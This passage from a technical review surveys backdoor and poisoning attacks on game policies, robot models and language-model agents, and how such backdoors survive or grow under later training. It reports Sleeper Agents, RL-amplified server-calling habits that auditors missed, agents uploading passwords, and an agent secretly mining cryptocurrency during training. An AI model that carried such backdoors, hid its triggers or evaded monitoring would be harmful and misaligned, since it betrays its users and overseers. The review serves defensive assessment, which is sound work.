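Ma and colleagues also tried super-fine-tuning, which repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate and had worked better than ordinary fine-tuning on backdoored image classifiers. In their experiments, it sharply reduced clean performance, which did not recover. Its effect on the backdoor is unclear, because they write in their main discussion that it lowered attack success faster than ordinary fine-tuning, but in an appendix that it lowered attack success less. Both statements could be true if attack success dropped quickly and then levelled off, although they do not offer this explanation.

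Liu and colleagues give figures for SCAB, their attack that plants a backdoor through a practice opponent. They took a backdoored policy for the game Surround, trained with PPO and an LSTM, and trained it further against normal opponents. The last column shows the policy's average return when an opponent spent 30% of its time steps on the trigger.

| Further training steps | Trigger success | Return without the trigger | Return with frequent triggers |
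|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.2% | 9.0 | 0.7 |
| 64,000 | 78.5% | 9.5 | 1.3 |
| 89,600 | 72.3% | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| 102,400 | 69.7% | 9.5 | 2.3 |
| 128,000 | 69.5% | 9.4 | 3.1 |

The backdoor remained a serious problem after fine-tuning. With a success rate of 69.5% and independent attempts, an opponent who shows the trigger twice has about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 97% before fine-tuning. An owner who checked only ordinary returns would have seen a slightly better policy.

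However, the test lasted only 128,000 steps, or about a hundred games if each was as long as those played by similar agents (about 1,240 steps). The attack's success changed little over the last few measurements, but they covered too short a period to show whether it had stopped falling. Liu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning is like using the trigger less often in the original training, and that their attack works even when the trigger is rare. But they do not account for the order of training. A network can forget what it is no longer trained on, so a much longer run might have removed more of the backdoor.

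A normal opponent might also occasionally stand still for four steps, which is SCAB's trigger. The victim would then respond as the adversary intended and gain nothing. That could account for some of the decline, and a backdoor might last longer if normal opponents never produced its trigger.

### Where in the network the backdoor sits

In larger robot policies, a backdoor's persistence depends greatly on how an adversary plants it. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. They usually learn by imitating demonstrations, so these results concern control policies in general rather than reinforcement learning.

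Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, compared four attacks on such a model after users had fine-tuned it on clean demonstrations. Three earlier attacks kept average success rates of only 7.8%, 27.4% and 31.7%. Their own attack, INFUSE, kept 95.3%. On a real robot arm, with everyday objects as triggers, INFUSE kept 79.8%, compared with 36.6% for the best-known earlier attack. (Their success rate combines the fall in task performance when the trigger appears with the policy's performance when it doesn't, so it is not a count of target actions.)

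The difference comes from where the backdoor is stored. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the model on several tasks, the parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce movements. INFUSE puts the backdoor only in the parts that change least. The result may overstate how well the attack would survive a user's training on unfamiliar tasks, because the tasks used to find the stable parts included those used to test persistence. A user who heavily retrained the image-processing parts might remove more of the backdoor.

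*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) tested a different attack on a similar model. Clean fine-tuning reduced attack success from 86.4% to 77.4% after 1,000 steps and to 73.4% after 5,000. Over the same period, success at the proper task fell from 95.2% to 90.2%. The backdoor redirects the robot along a chosen path, which takes skill, so part of the drop in attack success probably came from the robot becoming clumsier. A defender who measures only attack success could mistake this general loss of skill for removal of the backdoor.

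Language-model agents have the same problem. *Kerkoporta* (2026) reports that honest reinforcement learning restored a backdoored coding agent's performance but left its backdoor almost unchanged.

### Training against a known trigger

Further training is much more effective if the defender can show the policy the trigger, or a close copy recovered by a method such as BIRD. The defender can then correct the response directly. *TMT* (2026), a paper on defending vision-language-action models, sets out a simple version. The defender freezes a copy of the backdoored policy $\pi$ and trains a second copy $\pi'$ to minimise

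$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\|\pi'(o)-\pi(o)\|^2 + \|\pi'(\tilde o)-\pi(o)\|^2\Big]$$

where $o$ is an ordinary observation and $\tilde o$ is the same observation with the trigger added. The first term preserves the policy's normal behaviour. The second teaches it to act as if the trigger were absent. Clean fine-tuning has nothing equivalent to the second term, and so it affects the backdoor only indirectly.

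The backdoored policy already behaves well on ordinary observations, so it can supply the correct actions and the method does not require a clean policy. To get matching pairs, the defender runs two copies of the environment, one with the trigger and one without, and sends both the actions that the frozen policy chose for the copy without the trigger.

This repair is limited by what the defender knows about the trigger. If an adversary planted two backdoors and the defender found only one, the formula would not directly correct the other. The fine-tuning tests on UNIDOOR and SCAB did not include a recovered trigger, so they show what an owner can expect from further training without knowing the trigger.

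### Training software that plants the backdoor again

Retraining from random weights destroys any backdoor stored in the old weights, but it does not help if the source of the backdoor is still in the training system. Vyas and colleagues demonstrate this with TrojanentRL, an attack that uses a malicious experience buffer. The buffer contains a small detector for a white patch in the corner of the game screen, and it alters observations and rewards so that the policy learns the target action. Because the buffer is a software file that the owner reuses, it can backdoor every policy trained with it.

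The table compares TrojanentRL with TrojDRL, which alters training in a similar way but requires access to the main training code. Each cell gives TrojDRL's result first.

| Game | Attack success | Clean performance | Score lost when triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 98.9% / 97.2% | 98.7% / 100% | 87.8% / 100% |
| Breakout | 26.9% / 29.9% | 94.9% / 97.8% | 53.1% / 40.8% |
| Q*bert | 32.9% / 31.3% | 78.0% / 89.5% | 75.4% / 70.9% |
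| Space Invaders | 26.8% / 23.5% | 95.5% / 98.0% | 72.6% / 77.9% |
| Seaquest | 99.5% / 96.7% | 76.2% / 75.8% | 97.8% / 98.7% |
| Beam Rider | 100% / 100% | 90.0% / 91.3% | 93.5% / 92.2% |

Vyas and colleagues describe TrojanentRL as comparable or superior to TrojDRL, but "comparable" fits better. TrojanentRL's average attack success was 63.1%, against 64.1% for TrojDRL, and both attacks reduced the triggered policy's score by about 80%. TrojanentRL preserved somewhat more clean performance, averaging 92.1% against 88.9%. An adversary who controls only the buffer therefore loses very little effectiveness.

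Vyas and colleagues also claim that the backdoor survives full retraining, changes to the network's design, and every defence that relies on retraining or fine-tuning. Their experiments support the claim about full retraining fairly well, because they show that the buffer can plant a backdoor in a policy that starts from random weights. Retraining from scratch with the same buffer repeats that process.

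The other claims depend on the defender continuing to use the tampered software. The published tests of BIRD and SHINE did not include TrojanentRL. Even if the defender keeps using the software, the claims may not hold in some cases, because the buffer's detector might not recognise the approximate trigger that BIRD recovers and so might leave the rewards alone. If it did recognise the trigger, it could undo the repair as it happened.

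An owner can defeat the attack by replacing the buffer with a trusted version before retraining. The same applies to a malicious simulator or practice opponent, which would otherwise plant its backdoor again in each new policy. In their fine-tuning test, Liu and colleagues assumed that the owner had already stopped using the malicious opponent, but an owner who suspected nothing would have no reason to stop.

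### Poisoned data that does harm during fine-tuning

In some attacks, honest further training causes the damage. Teams often train a policy on recorded data first and then fine-tune it through live interaction, because this requires less trial and error in the real environment. Yu, Kang and Zhang (2024), in *Offline Reward Perturbation Boosts Distributional Shift in Online RL*, altered rewards in the recorded data so that the policy performed normally after the first stage but got worse when live training began. This is poisoning rather than a backdoor, because there is no trigger, but as with a backdoor, the policy can pass an early test and still perform badly later.

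The attack inflates the value estimates that the agent uses to compare actions. Suppose three actions are really worth 8, 5 and 2, and poisoning raises the estimates to 12, 9 and 6. The ranking is unchanged, so the agent still picks the best action and passes its test. Once live training begins, experience corrects the estimate for the best action from 12 to 8. The second action, still overestimated at 9, now looks better, so the agent switches to it. The agent returns to the best action once experience corrects the second estimate too. With many possible actions, this process can take much longer.

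*Poisoning Offline Reinforcement Learning to Promote Distributional Shift in Online Finetuning*, an earlier draft of the paper, gives results for three simulated robots with 2% of the recorded steps altered. Early in live training, the return on Walker2d fell from about 3,800 to 2,500, while policies trained on clean data fluctuated between 3,200 and 4,000. On Hopper, the return fell from about 3,000 to 2,600. The adversary did not need access to the victim's policy or the live environment.

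The adversary could change a reward by up to 5, which is large compared with Hopper's normal range of 0 to 6, so a careful audit of the dataset might find the altered rewards. The policy eventually recovers because the live rewards are genuine, but even a temporary failure could be serious for a physical robot or a medical system. Performance often drops at the transition to live training even without an attack, so the owner might treat the failure as an ordinary training problem.

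### A backdoor activated by deleting data

Privacy rules can require a company to delete data that a person or organisation contributed, and sometimes to remove the data's influence from trained models, which is called machine unlearning. *UBA-ORL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a deletion request can activate a backdoor in a policy trained on recorded data.

The adversary contributes two batches of recordings. Both contain the trigger and high rewards, but one links the trigger to harmful actions and the other to normal ones. While both are in the dataset, the second batch largely cancels the first. The adversary then asks the company to delete the second batch. When the company retrains without it, the backdoor becomes much stronger.

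Wang and colleagues tested this on two simulated robots with three learning algorithms. In the main experiments, the company carried out the request by retraining from scratch, the most thorough method available. The table shows how many points of return the policy lost when the trigger appeared for up to ten consecutive steps. A negative number means the policy scored higher with the trigger.

| Robot and algorithm | Before deletion | After deleting ordinary data | After deleting the second batch |
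|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3+BC | 173 | 244 | 934 |
| Hopper, BCQ | 663 | 405 | 1,626 |
| Hopper, IQL | 936 | 787 | 1,110 |
| Walker2d, TD3+BC | 131 | 219 | 786 |
| Walker2d, BCQ | −106 | −303 | 877 |
| Walker2d, IQL | 217 | −154 | 464 |

On average, the trigger reduced the policy's return by 10% before the batch of recordings was deleted and by 33% after the policy was retrained without it. Deleting the same number of ordinary recordings had little effect on this loss or reduced it, so the increase seems to come from removing that batch rather than from retraining on less data. An approximate unlearning method, which edits the policy without full retraining, produced 69% to 91% of the same increase in the three cases tested.

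Two of the six results are less convincing. With IQL on Hopper, the trigger already reduced the return by 26% before the deletion, so the backdoor was poorly hidden. With BCQ on Walker2d, the return with the trigger hardly changed, from 1,822 to 1,777. The gap widened because the return without the trigger rose from 1,716 to 2,654.

The second batch can also hide the backdoor from an assessor who searches for triggers, because it can make the policy respond almost normally even to the correct trigger. An assessor who found no trigger before a deletion may therefore find one afterwards. Wang and colleagues suggest auditing a policy's response to triggers immediately before and after each deletion, but have not built a defence.

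The attack works only if the company records which batch each contribution came from and lets the contributor delete one batch while keeping another. If the company deletes everything from that contributor, the attack fails. The adversary also supplied up to 10% of the dataset in five of the six cases and 15% in the other, and Wang and colleagues tuned the proportions separately for each case.

### What an earlier test covers after further training

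A test result applies only to the exact weights that the assessor tested. It doesn't cover the policy after further training, even if that training was honest and improved the score. The assessor should repeat the tests after the last step that changes the weights, even if that step is a routine update or deletion, and record a hash of the tested file so that later readers can tell which version passed.

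A backdoor test done before fine-tuning is still of some use afterwards. If the team fine-tuned the policy with trusted software and clean data, fine-tuning is unlikely to have added a backdoor, and the main remaining risk is a backdoor that the first test missed. If the simulator, buffer or dataset came from someone else, that source could have added a new one. Keeping the earlier version of the policy lets the assessor run both versions on the same observations, including any suspected triggers, and compare their responses. The team can also return to the earlier version if performance collapses during live training.

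When a test finds a backdoor, clean fine-tuning alone is not enough reason to accept the policy. After fine-tuning, the assessor should present the trigger again and measure both attack success and clean performance. If the team retrains from scratch, it first needs to replace any suspect software and remove the suspect data, including every batch from the same contributor.

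## Language-model agents trained in several stages

Further training by an honest developer can also strengthen a backdoor that an adversary planted at an earlier stage. The clearest example comes from language models that act as agents by writing code, running commands or browsing websites. Developers train these models in several stages.

### Pretraining, imitation and reinforcement learning

A language model starts pretraining with random weights and learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, much of it from the public web. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate good examples, such as answers to questions or recordings of an agent completing a task. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes last, the model writes its own answers and learns from the score each one receives. The score may come from a reward model (a second network trained to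 predict which answers people prefer) or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

Most of the robot and game policies discussed so far were trained entirely by reinforcement learning, starting from random weights. In language models, reinforcement learning is a form of fine-tuning, because it adjusts a model that can already do much of the task. "Access during fine-tuning" could therefore mean access to the examples, the preference labels or the environment in which the agent trains.

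| Stage | What an outsider might supply | What limits the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages | Every later stage may weaken the backdoor |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Examples, including the target action | The dataset is smaller and easier to review |
| Reinforcement learning from human preferences | Prompts and preference labels | The model writes the answers it learns from |
| Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | Tasks, or a website or tool the agent uses | The developer's code calculates the reward |

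Someone who supplies a finished model to another developer controls every stage up to the handover.

### A nearly constant number of poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that training on a larger dataset mostly does not dilute the effect of poisoned text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and generally gave larger models proportionally more text. The poisoned documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents had no effect, but 250 worked at every model size, even though they made up 0.0035% of the smallest models' standard training text and 0.00016% of the largest models'.

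The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present, using datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They summarised the results with a fitted formula for the attack success rate,

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. They caution that other formulas could fit the data too. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and a backdoor that switched the answer to German, passing 80% took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes tested.

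The number of poisoned examples is therefore a better measure of the risk to a language model than the poisoning rate. For agents, the attack's success rate can rise sharply once that number passes a threshold. Boisvert and colleagues added poisoned recordings to about 4,000 clean recordings of an agent using a shop's customer-service tools. Forty poisoned recordings had no effect, 80 produced a 1% success rate, and 100 produced 97%.

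The position of the poisoned examples within fine-tuning also matters. When Souly and colleagues put them all at the start, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced attack success almost to zero. Putting at least 100 of them at the end worked well with a constant learning rate, but failed when the learning rate decayed towards zero, because the model was barely updating by the time it reached the poisoned data.

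Planting a backdoor with 250 documents is also easier than making it last into a finished product. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic later training, but they did train some models on examples that directly contradicted the backdoor. About 100 of these examples cut attack success in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%.

Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tracked a backdoor through every training stage of a command-line agent. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, about 500,000 documents by their figures. The finished 4-billion-parameter agent ran a malicious command about 92% of the time when the trigger was an ordinary file path in the user's request, and 10% of the time when the trigger was a rare string inserted into an unrelated task. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string still triggered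 the command in 1.4% of cases, although that figure comes from a single training run.

### Poisoned human preferences

An adversary who can only label answers has a harder task. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied a dishonest worker hired to compare pairs of answers. The worker adds a trigger word to harmful requests and marks the more harmful answer as better. If the attack works, anyone who knows the word can make the finished model comply with harmful requests.

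Poisoning only 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 conversations, was enough to corrupt the reward model. Its accuracy at preferring the harmless answer fell from about 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Getting the backdoor into the language model required poisoning about 5%, or more than 2,000 conversations. The worker can neither write the model's answers nor score them during reinforcement learning, so the attack works only if the model produces harmful answers to triggered prompts by itself and the corrupted reward model scores them highly enough to change the language model's behaviour.

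Training for two passes instead of one, or poisoning only requests about a single topic, lowered the required poisoning rate to 3%. When the general attack succeeded, the backdoor also worked on topics absent from the poisoned data. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data did not have this effect, so reinforcement learning made the backdoor harder to plant but effective on more topics once it was planted.

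Later results are mixed. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model, which removes one obstacle for the adversary. *SAFER* (2025) cites work by Pathmanathan and colleagues in which poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to plant a backdoor this way. But in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), poisoning 10% of the comparisons produced success rates of only 30% on one model and 7% on another. The experimenters concluded that a preference learned from the comparisons carries over only partly to the answers a model writes. In attacks on robot and game policies, by contrast, the adversary often sets a numerical reward for the target action directly.

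Training can be poisoned even when automatic checks assign the rewards. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of poisoned data among the training tasks was enough to plant a backdoor that bypassed a model's safety training.

### How honest reinforcement learning amplified a planted habit

In the attacks above, clean training after the poisoning does not help the adversary and may hinder the attack. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that depends on such training. The adversary adds supervised fine-tuning examples in which the model sends the user's question to an outside server and uses the reply in its answer. After this stage, the model does this in only 0% to 0.2% of responses. The developer then runs ordinary reinforcement learning on clean tasks, with reward code that works correctly.

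The adversary runs the server and makes it return correct answers. Responses that use the server therefore score better than the model's own attempts, and training makes them more common. Across the experiments, the share of responses that used the server rose to 40–98% on training prompts and 13–30% on held-out ones. The adversary never touched the reinforcement learning data, the reward code or the training software.

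The models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, learned through an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each answer gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The model might write four answers to a hard question and get only one right, the one that uses the server. With rewards of 1 and 0, that answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58, so the update makes the model more likely to use the server. If all four answers are correct, every advantage is zero and the update does not reinforce using the server. The attack therefore relies on tasks that the model often gets wrong.

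A simplified calculation shows why the habit can stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly. Let $p$ be the probability that the model uses the server, and let $\Delta$ be the extra reward it earns by doing so. For a model choosing between these two options, basic policy-gradient training shifts the log-odds of using the server at a rate proportional to

$$p(1-p)\,\Delta$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is about 0.002 at $p = 0.2\%$ and 0.25 at $p = 50\%$, which is 125 times as large. GRPO's scaling changes these numbers, but GRPO still can reinforce only behavior that the model sometimes produces.

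Lai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B used the server in 0% of training responses for the first 144 steps and in nearly all of them by step 300. They also report that responses using the server first earned higher rewards than others at about step 80. This is possible only if some responses had used the server by then, so the 0% may be rounded. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the habit began to spread around step 40.

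A developer watching the scores would think training was going well. In one Qwen3-8B run, accuracy on the training tasks rose from 44% to 97%, while the share of responses that used the server rose from 2% to 97%. If the model's accuracy without the server had stayed at 44% and the server had always been right, overall accuracy would have been 74% at step 80, when the model used the server for 53% of responses, and 89% at step 96, when it used the server for 81%. The measured figures were 80% and 91%, so the server accounts for most of the improvement.

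### Triggers in the developer's own tasks

Lai and colleagues also built a version that uses the server only when a trigger is present. The trigger was a stock instruction for multiple-choice questions. The developer's clean training tasks already contained this instruction, so they activated the backdoor during reinforcement learning, and the reward could then strengthen it. This would not have happened if the trigger had never appeared during reinforcement learning.

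On held-out prompts with the trigger, Qwen3-8B's use of the server rose from about 1% to 30%, while its use without the trigger stayed at zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 used the server about 73% of the time with the trigger, but also about 7% of the time without the trigger, so its backdoor was less hidden. The triggered version needed a few dozen poisoned examples on Qwen3-8B, compared with about 3,000 for the version that responds to every prompt.

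The server's replies can also have a lasting effect on the model. In one experiment, each reply recommended a brand of 3D printer and told the model to copy the recommendation. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model's whole response, including the copied text. By step 380, Qwen3-8B mentioned the brand in 68% of answers to held-out questions about printers, up from 7%.

In a second experiment, the replies included insecure code. When the model answered held-out coding questions without the server, the share of insecure answers rose from 6% to 72%. A model trained without the planted habit stayed at 2%, which is good evidence that the replies caused the change. Cutting off the server after training would therefore not undo this kind of damage.

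### Where the amplification failed

When Lai and colleagues repeated the 600-step training on a model with a lower poisoning rate, reinforcement learning failed to amplify the backdoor. As in the calculation above, the backdoor behavior may have been too rare to be reinforced. At 64 responses per step, 600 steps produce 38,400 responses, so a behavior with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in any one response would have only about a 4% chance of occurring even once. The exact threshold is unclear because the paper gives the lower poisoning rate as 2%, but an appendix puts poisoned examples at less than 1% of the data in all the experiments.

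The server also had to stay reachable throughout training. The practice environment ran any correctly formatted command the model wrote and let the model connect to the internet. If a developer blocks outside connections during reinforcement learning, using the server earns no reward and the habit should not spread, although it would remain in the weights at its original strength.

The attempt to shape behaviour failed on Claude Haiku 4.5, which identified the brand recommendation as an attempt at advertising and refused to copy it. Lai and colleagues attribute the refusal to the model's safety training. The model still sent users' questions to the server, and it might not have refused to copy a subtler bias.

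The conditions also favoured the adversary, because the server had the correct answer to every question, including the held-out ones that the model had not seen in training. The rise in held-out accuracy from about 10% to 30% therefore does not show that the model became more capable. A real adversary would have to guess which public datasets the developer would use, or run a model that could answer the questions better than the victim.

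### Auditing the training transcripts

Every use of the server left a visible command in the training transcripts, yet two automatic reviewers were poor at detecting these commands. Lai and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3, a model that detects harmful content, on 409 responses from the Claude Haiku 4.5 training run. The model flagged 13, none of which used the server. This is unsurprising, because sending a maths question to a website is not harmful content.

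The researchers then used Claude Haiku as a general auditor and refined its instructions several times. The best version flagged 22 responses, one of which was a real case (4.5% precision). The paper does not report how many uses of the server the auditor missed.

Lai and colleagues suggest that a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool calls would probably catch the attack. But the auditor's final instructions already included flagging requests to outside addresses, so the poor result may have more to do with the auditing model than with its instructions.

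A simpler check would be to list every outside address that the practice environment contacted. An environment for arithmetic and multiple-choice questions has no reason to contact any, so almost any entry would be worth investigating. The paper did not test this check, but it describes a case that supports it. During reinforcement learning, Alibaba's ROME agent opened a hidden connection to an outside machine and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency. Firewall alerts revealed this activity, which the training monitoring had missed.

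### Backdoors that survive without growing

Earlier research mainly tested whether a backdoor survives later training. The best-known study is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave badly when a trigger appeared, for example by writing code with security holes. They then applied safety training, including reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the code backdoors remained active, and in one setup the rate of insecure code rose slightly. Hubinger and colleagues thought noise or the model's improved ability might explain the rise.

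The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes some models from the study that hid bad behaviour better after being trained against it, because they had learned to recognise their triggers more precisely. Souly and colleagues add that the backdoors persisted most in larger models and that supervised fine-tuning was the most effective way to remove them.

Zhan and colleagues measured the two later stages separately on coding agents. The trigger was a comment in a file, and the target action was to upload a file of passwords and keys. They also tested a backdoor that the adversary had strengthened before release to withstand further training. The ordinary backdoor had an attack success rate of 100% before the developer's training began. The table shows the success rates after training.

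| Model size | Ordinary, after SFT | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened, after SFT | Strengthened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Clean supervised fine-tuning weakened the backdoor far more than reinforcement learning, which had almost no effect. In a second test, with the trigger placed as early as possible, the ordinary backdoor's success rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but with only 100 test cases, the increase could be due to chance. Planting the backdoor also left an obvious sign of tampering in this model, which solved 101 of 300 benchmark tasks before and 20 afterwards.

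Boisvert and colleagues found that further training weakened the backdoor even less. The attack success rate stayed above 90% after clean supervised fine-tuning on thousands of examples. In a separate test, three passes of reinforcement learning raised an agent's success rate at its proper task from 35% to 45%, while the attack success rate only fell from 99.7% to 99.6%.

Rewards explain much of the difference between these results and the amplification. Boisvert and colleagues used tasks without the trigger, so the planted action neither gained nor lost reward. In the experiments by Lai and colleagues, the planted action occurred during training and earned more reward than the alternatives. They expect reinforcement learning to suppress a planted action that occurs during training and lowers the reward. An assessor who knows of a suspicious behaviour can therefore ask whether it would occur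 during the planned training and whether it would increase the reward.

### Searching the model for hidden behaviour

Several groups have tried to find backdoors in language models without waiting for the trigger to appear. Some methods, such as linear probes, require knowing roughly what to look for. These probes are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity during examples of good and bad behaviour. Another method, the Trigger-in-the-Haystack scanner, is meant to make a model repeat poisoned examples it has memorised.

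Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use a clean public model as a reference. The auditor trains the reference to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly do not contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and calculates, for each prompt $x$,

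$$s(x) = \sum_{l}\left(1 - \frac{h_l^{\text{ref}}(x)\cdot h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)}{\|h_l^{\text{ref}}(x)\|\,\|h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)\|}\right)$$

where $h_l$ is the activity at layer $l$ of the reference or the suspect. A high score means that the suspect is processing the prompt in a way that its ordinary behaviour does not predict. Prompts with a meaning close to the trigger's often score highly too, so the auditor may get a clue without finding the trigger itself.

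Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts for each suspect model and scored each ranking from 0 to 1, with higher scores for placing relevant groups near the top. Scores for eight backdoored models ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random order. The lowest score was for a reconstruction of a *Sleeper Agents* model, which had a random baseline of 0.17.

With this method, an auditor is unlikely to find a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt resembles it. The auditor also needs a clean reference model, and the method was tested only on suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Its output is a ranking that a person has to interpret, so it can't certify a model as clean.

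An adversary who knows about the method can try to make the suspect's activity resemble the reference's. In a test on one backdoor, this moved the most relevant group from first place to 86th, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time. Haselhorst and colleagues take this as a sign that hiding the backdoor means sacrificing its effectiveness. The amplification results make this less reassuring, because an adversary might accept a weak backdoor and rely on later reinforcement learning to strengthen it. Nobody appears to have tested this combination.

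The method might also detect some latent backdoors that are still too weak to show in ordinary tests. While Haselhorst and colleagues were planting one of their own backdoors, the warning signal appeared within the first few dozen training steps, before the backdoor worked reliably. The method would not suit the version by Lai and colleagues that responds to every prompt, because that version has no narrow trigger to set it apart.

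Other defences have raised false alarms or missed most of the poison. Boisvert and colleagues tested a detector that compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and watches for activity linked to the changes. It caught every attack but also flagged 97% to 100% of legitimate tasks. They also screened poisoned training data with four safety models. At best, one model caught 69% of the poisoned samples without false alarms, in recordings from an agent that had visited booby-trapped web pages. That left more than 370 poisoned samples, and their web attack had begun to work at 225.

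### Which lessons apply to robots and games

The same amplification could affect a robot policy that first learns from demonstrations and then improves through practice. Someone who contributed demonstrations might plant a rare response, and a tampered simulator or practice partner might then reward it. Liu and colleagues built a practice opponent that gives this kind of reward by losing on purpose when the victim responds to its trigger. No published experiment appears to combine such rewards with a response planted in advance.

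An adversary who can influence rewards may not need to plant a habit in a game policy trained from random weights. An untrained policy that chooses from a short list of actions often takes the target action by chance, so the adversary can reinforce it often. A language model would almost never contact an unknown server by chance, so the early poisoning was essential.

It is less clear whether a fixed number of poisoned examples would be enough for a control policy. The language models in those experiments were far larger than most game and robot networks, and the poisoned examples explicitly included the desired output. Published attacks on control policies do not settle the question because they have mostly varied the poisoning rate.

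Other parts of the threat depend on language and tools. A walking robot does not learn from web pages, copy advertisements into its answers or send questions to a server. It also has no safety training to make it refuse suspicious instructions, and its training record is a list of numbers that a language-model auditor cannot easily interpret. Vision-language-action models face both kinds of risk because developers usually build them on pretrained language models and then train them to control a robot. Someone assessing such a model needs to know where its text, images, demonstrations and simulator came from.

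## Deciding when to check and what to check for

A threat model is most useful when the assessor uses it to schedule checks. Some evidence exists only during training, and a test result stops applying once someone changes the weights. The natural times to check are before training, during training, after the last change to the weights, and at installation.

### Before training

The first check covers everything that will enter the training run, including the learning library, the simulator, recorded data, supplied opponents and any downloaded starting policy. The team gets each item from its original publisher, fixes the exact version and records a hash. The team should accept opponents only as weights, which blocks SCAB in its published form.

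The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) advises organisations to keep outside data on isolated systems until they have tested it, and to maintain a bill of materials (a list of a system's components). Agencies from seven other countries, including the US and the UK, co-signed the guidance, and the Centre updated it in March 2026.

Governments published two templates for such lists in 2026. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, presents the minimum contents that the G7 countries agreed on for AI systems. This template is voluntary, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). NCSC New Zealand's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) published* (2026) announced an updated general template for ordinary software, such as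 a simulator.

When an advisory names a compromised release, as happened with PyTorch Lightning, a team can use its bill of materials to look up which policies it trained with that release. The bill of materials alone does not show whether any component has been tampered with.

Checks before training stop an adversary who swaps a package or dataset on its way to the team. They are much less likely to stop a simulator developer who puts malicious code in the official release, because the release will match its published hash. The team might notice the malicious code only by reading the code or testing the simulator's behaviour. Checks before training also don't stop a person who gains access once training has begun.

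### During training

During training, the team can record rewards and actions at the environment and compare them with the data the policy learns from. Differences can expose a malicious experience buffer or an attack that rewrites recorded actions. Some libraries rescale rewards on purpose, so the comparison should account for the team's own settings.

Other warning signs are less specific. Ma and colleagues propose tracking sharpness. An abnormal jump in sharpness is a reason to investigate a policy but not to discard it.

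Training runs often stop and restart from a checkpoint, and an insider could tamper with the checkpoint before the restart. In *Signing the Future* (2026), a podcast from the Open Source Security Foundation, the engineer Mihai Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' work this way. The sabotaged models only became less accurate, but an adversary could plant a backdoor by the same method. The team should therefore hash each checkpoint when saving it and check the hash before restarting.

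These checks can catch a component's author or an intruder who interferes with the owner's run, provided that person cannot also edit the logs. They cannot catch the publisher of a backdoored starting policy, who finished before logging began, or a contractor who edits the weights after the run.

### After the last weight change

Fine-tuning, pruning, rounding the weights, converting the file and retraining after a deletion request all produce a new policy, so backdoor tests belong after the last of these steps. The Australian Cyber Security Centre similarly recommends testing every new version before approving it and keeping a registry of approved versions.

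This is the first point at which a test can detect a backdoor added by anyone who had access to the weights, from the original publisher to the conversion contractor. However, a policy can pass the tests and still have a backdoor if they don't find its trigger.

The Centre also suggests that pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model can help reduce some poisoning. Published experiments on clean fine-tuning give little reason to rely on this, and a team that tries it needs to repeat the tests because the weights have changed again.

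### At installation

The last check is whether the file on the robot is the one the team tested. Just before loading the policy, the robot's software recalculates the file's hash and compares it with the one in the registry. This prevents the robot from loading a file that someone swapped in after testing. It does not detect a backdoor that was already in the tested file, and an intruder who controls the robot's computer could disable the check.

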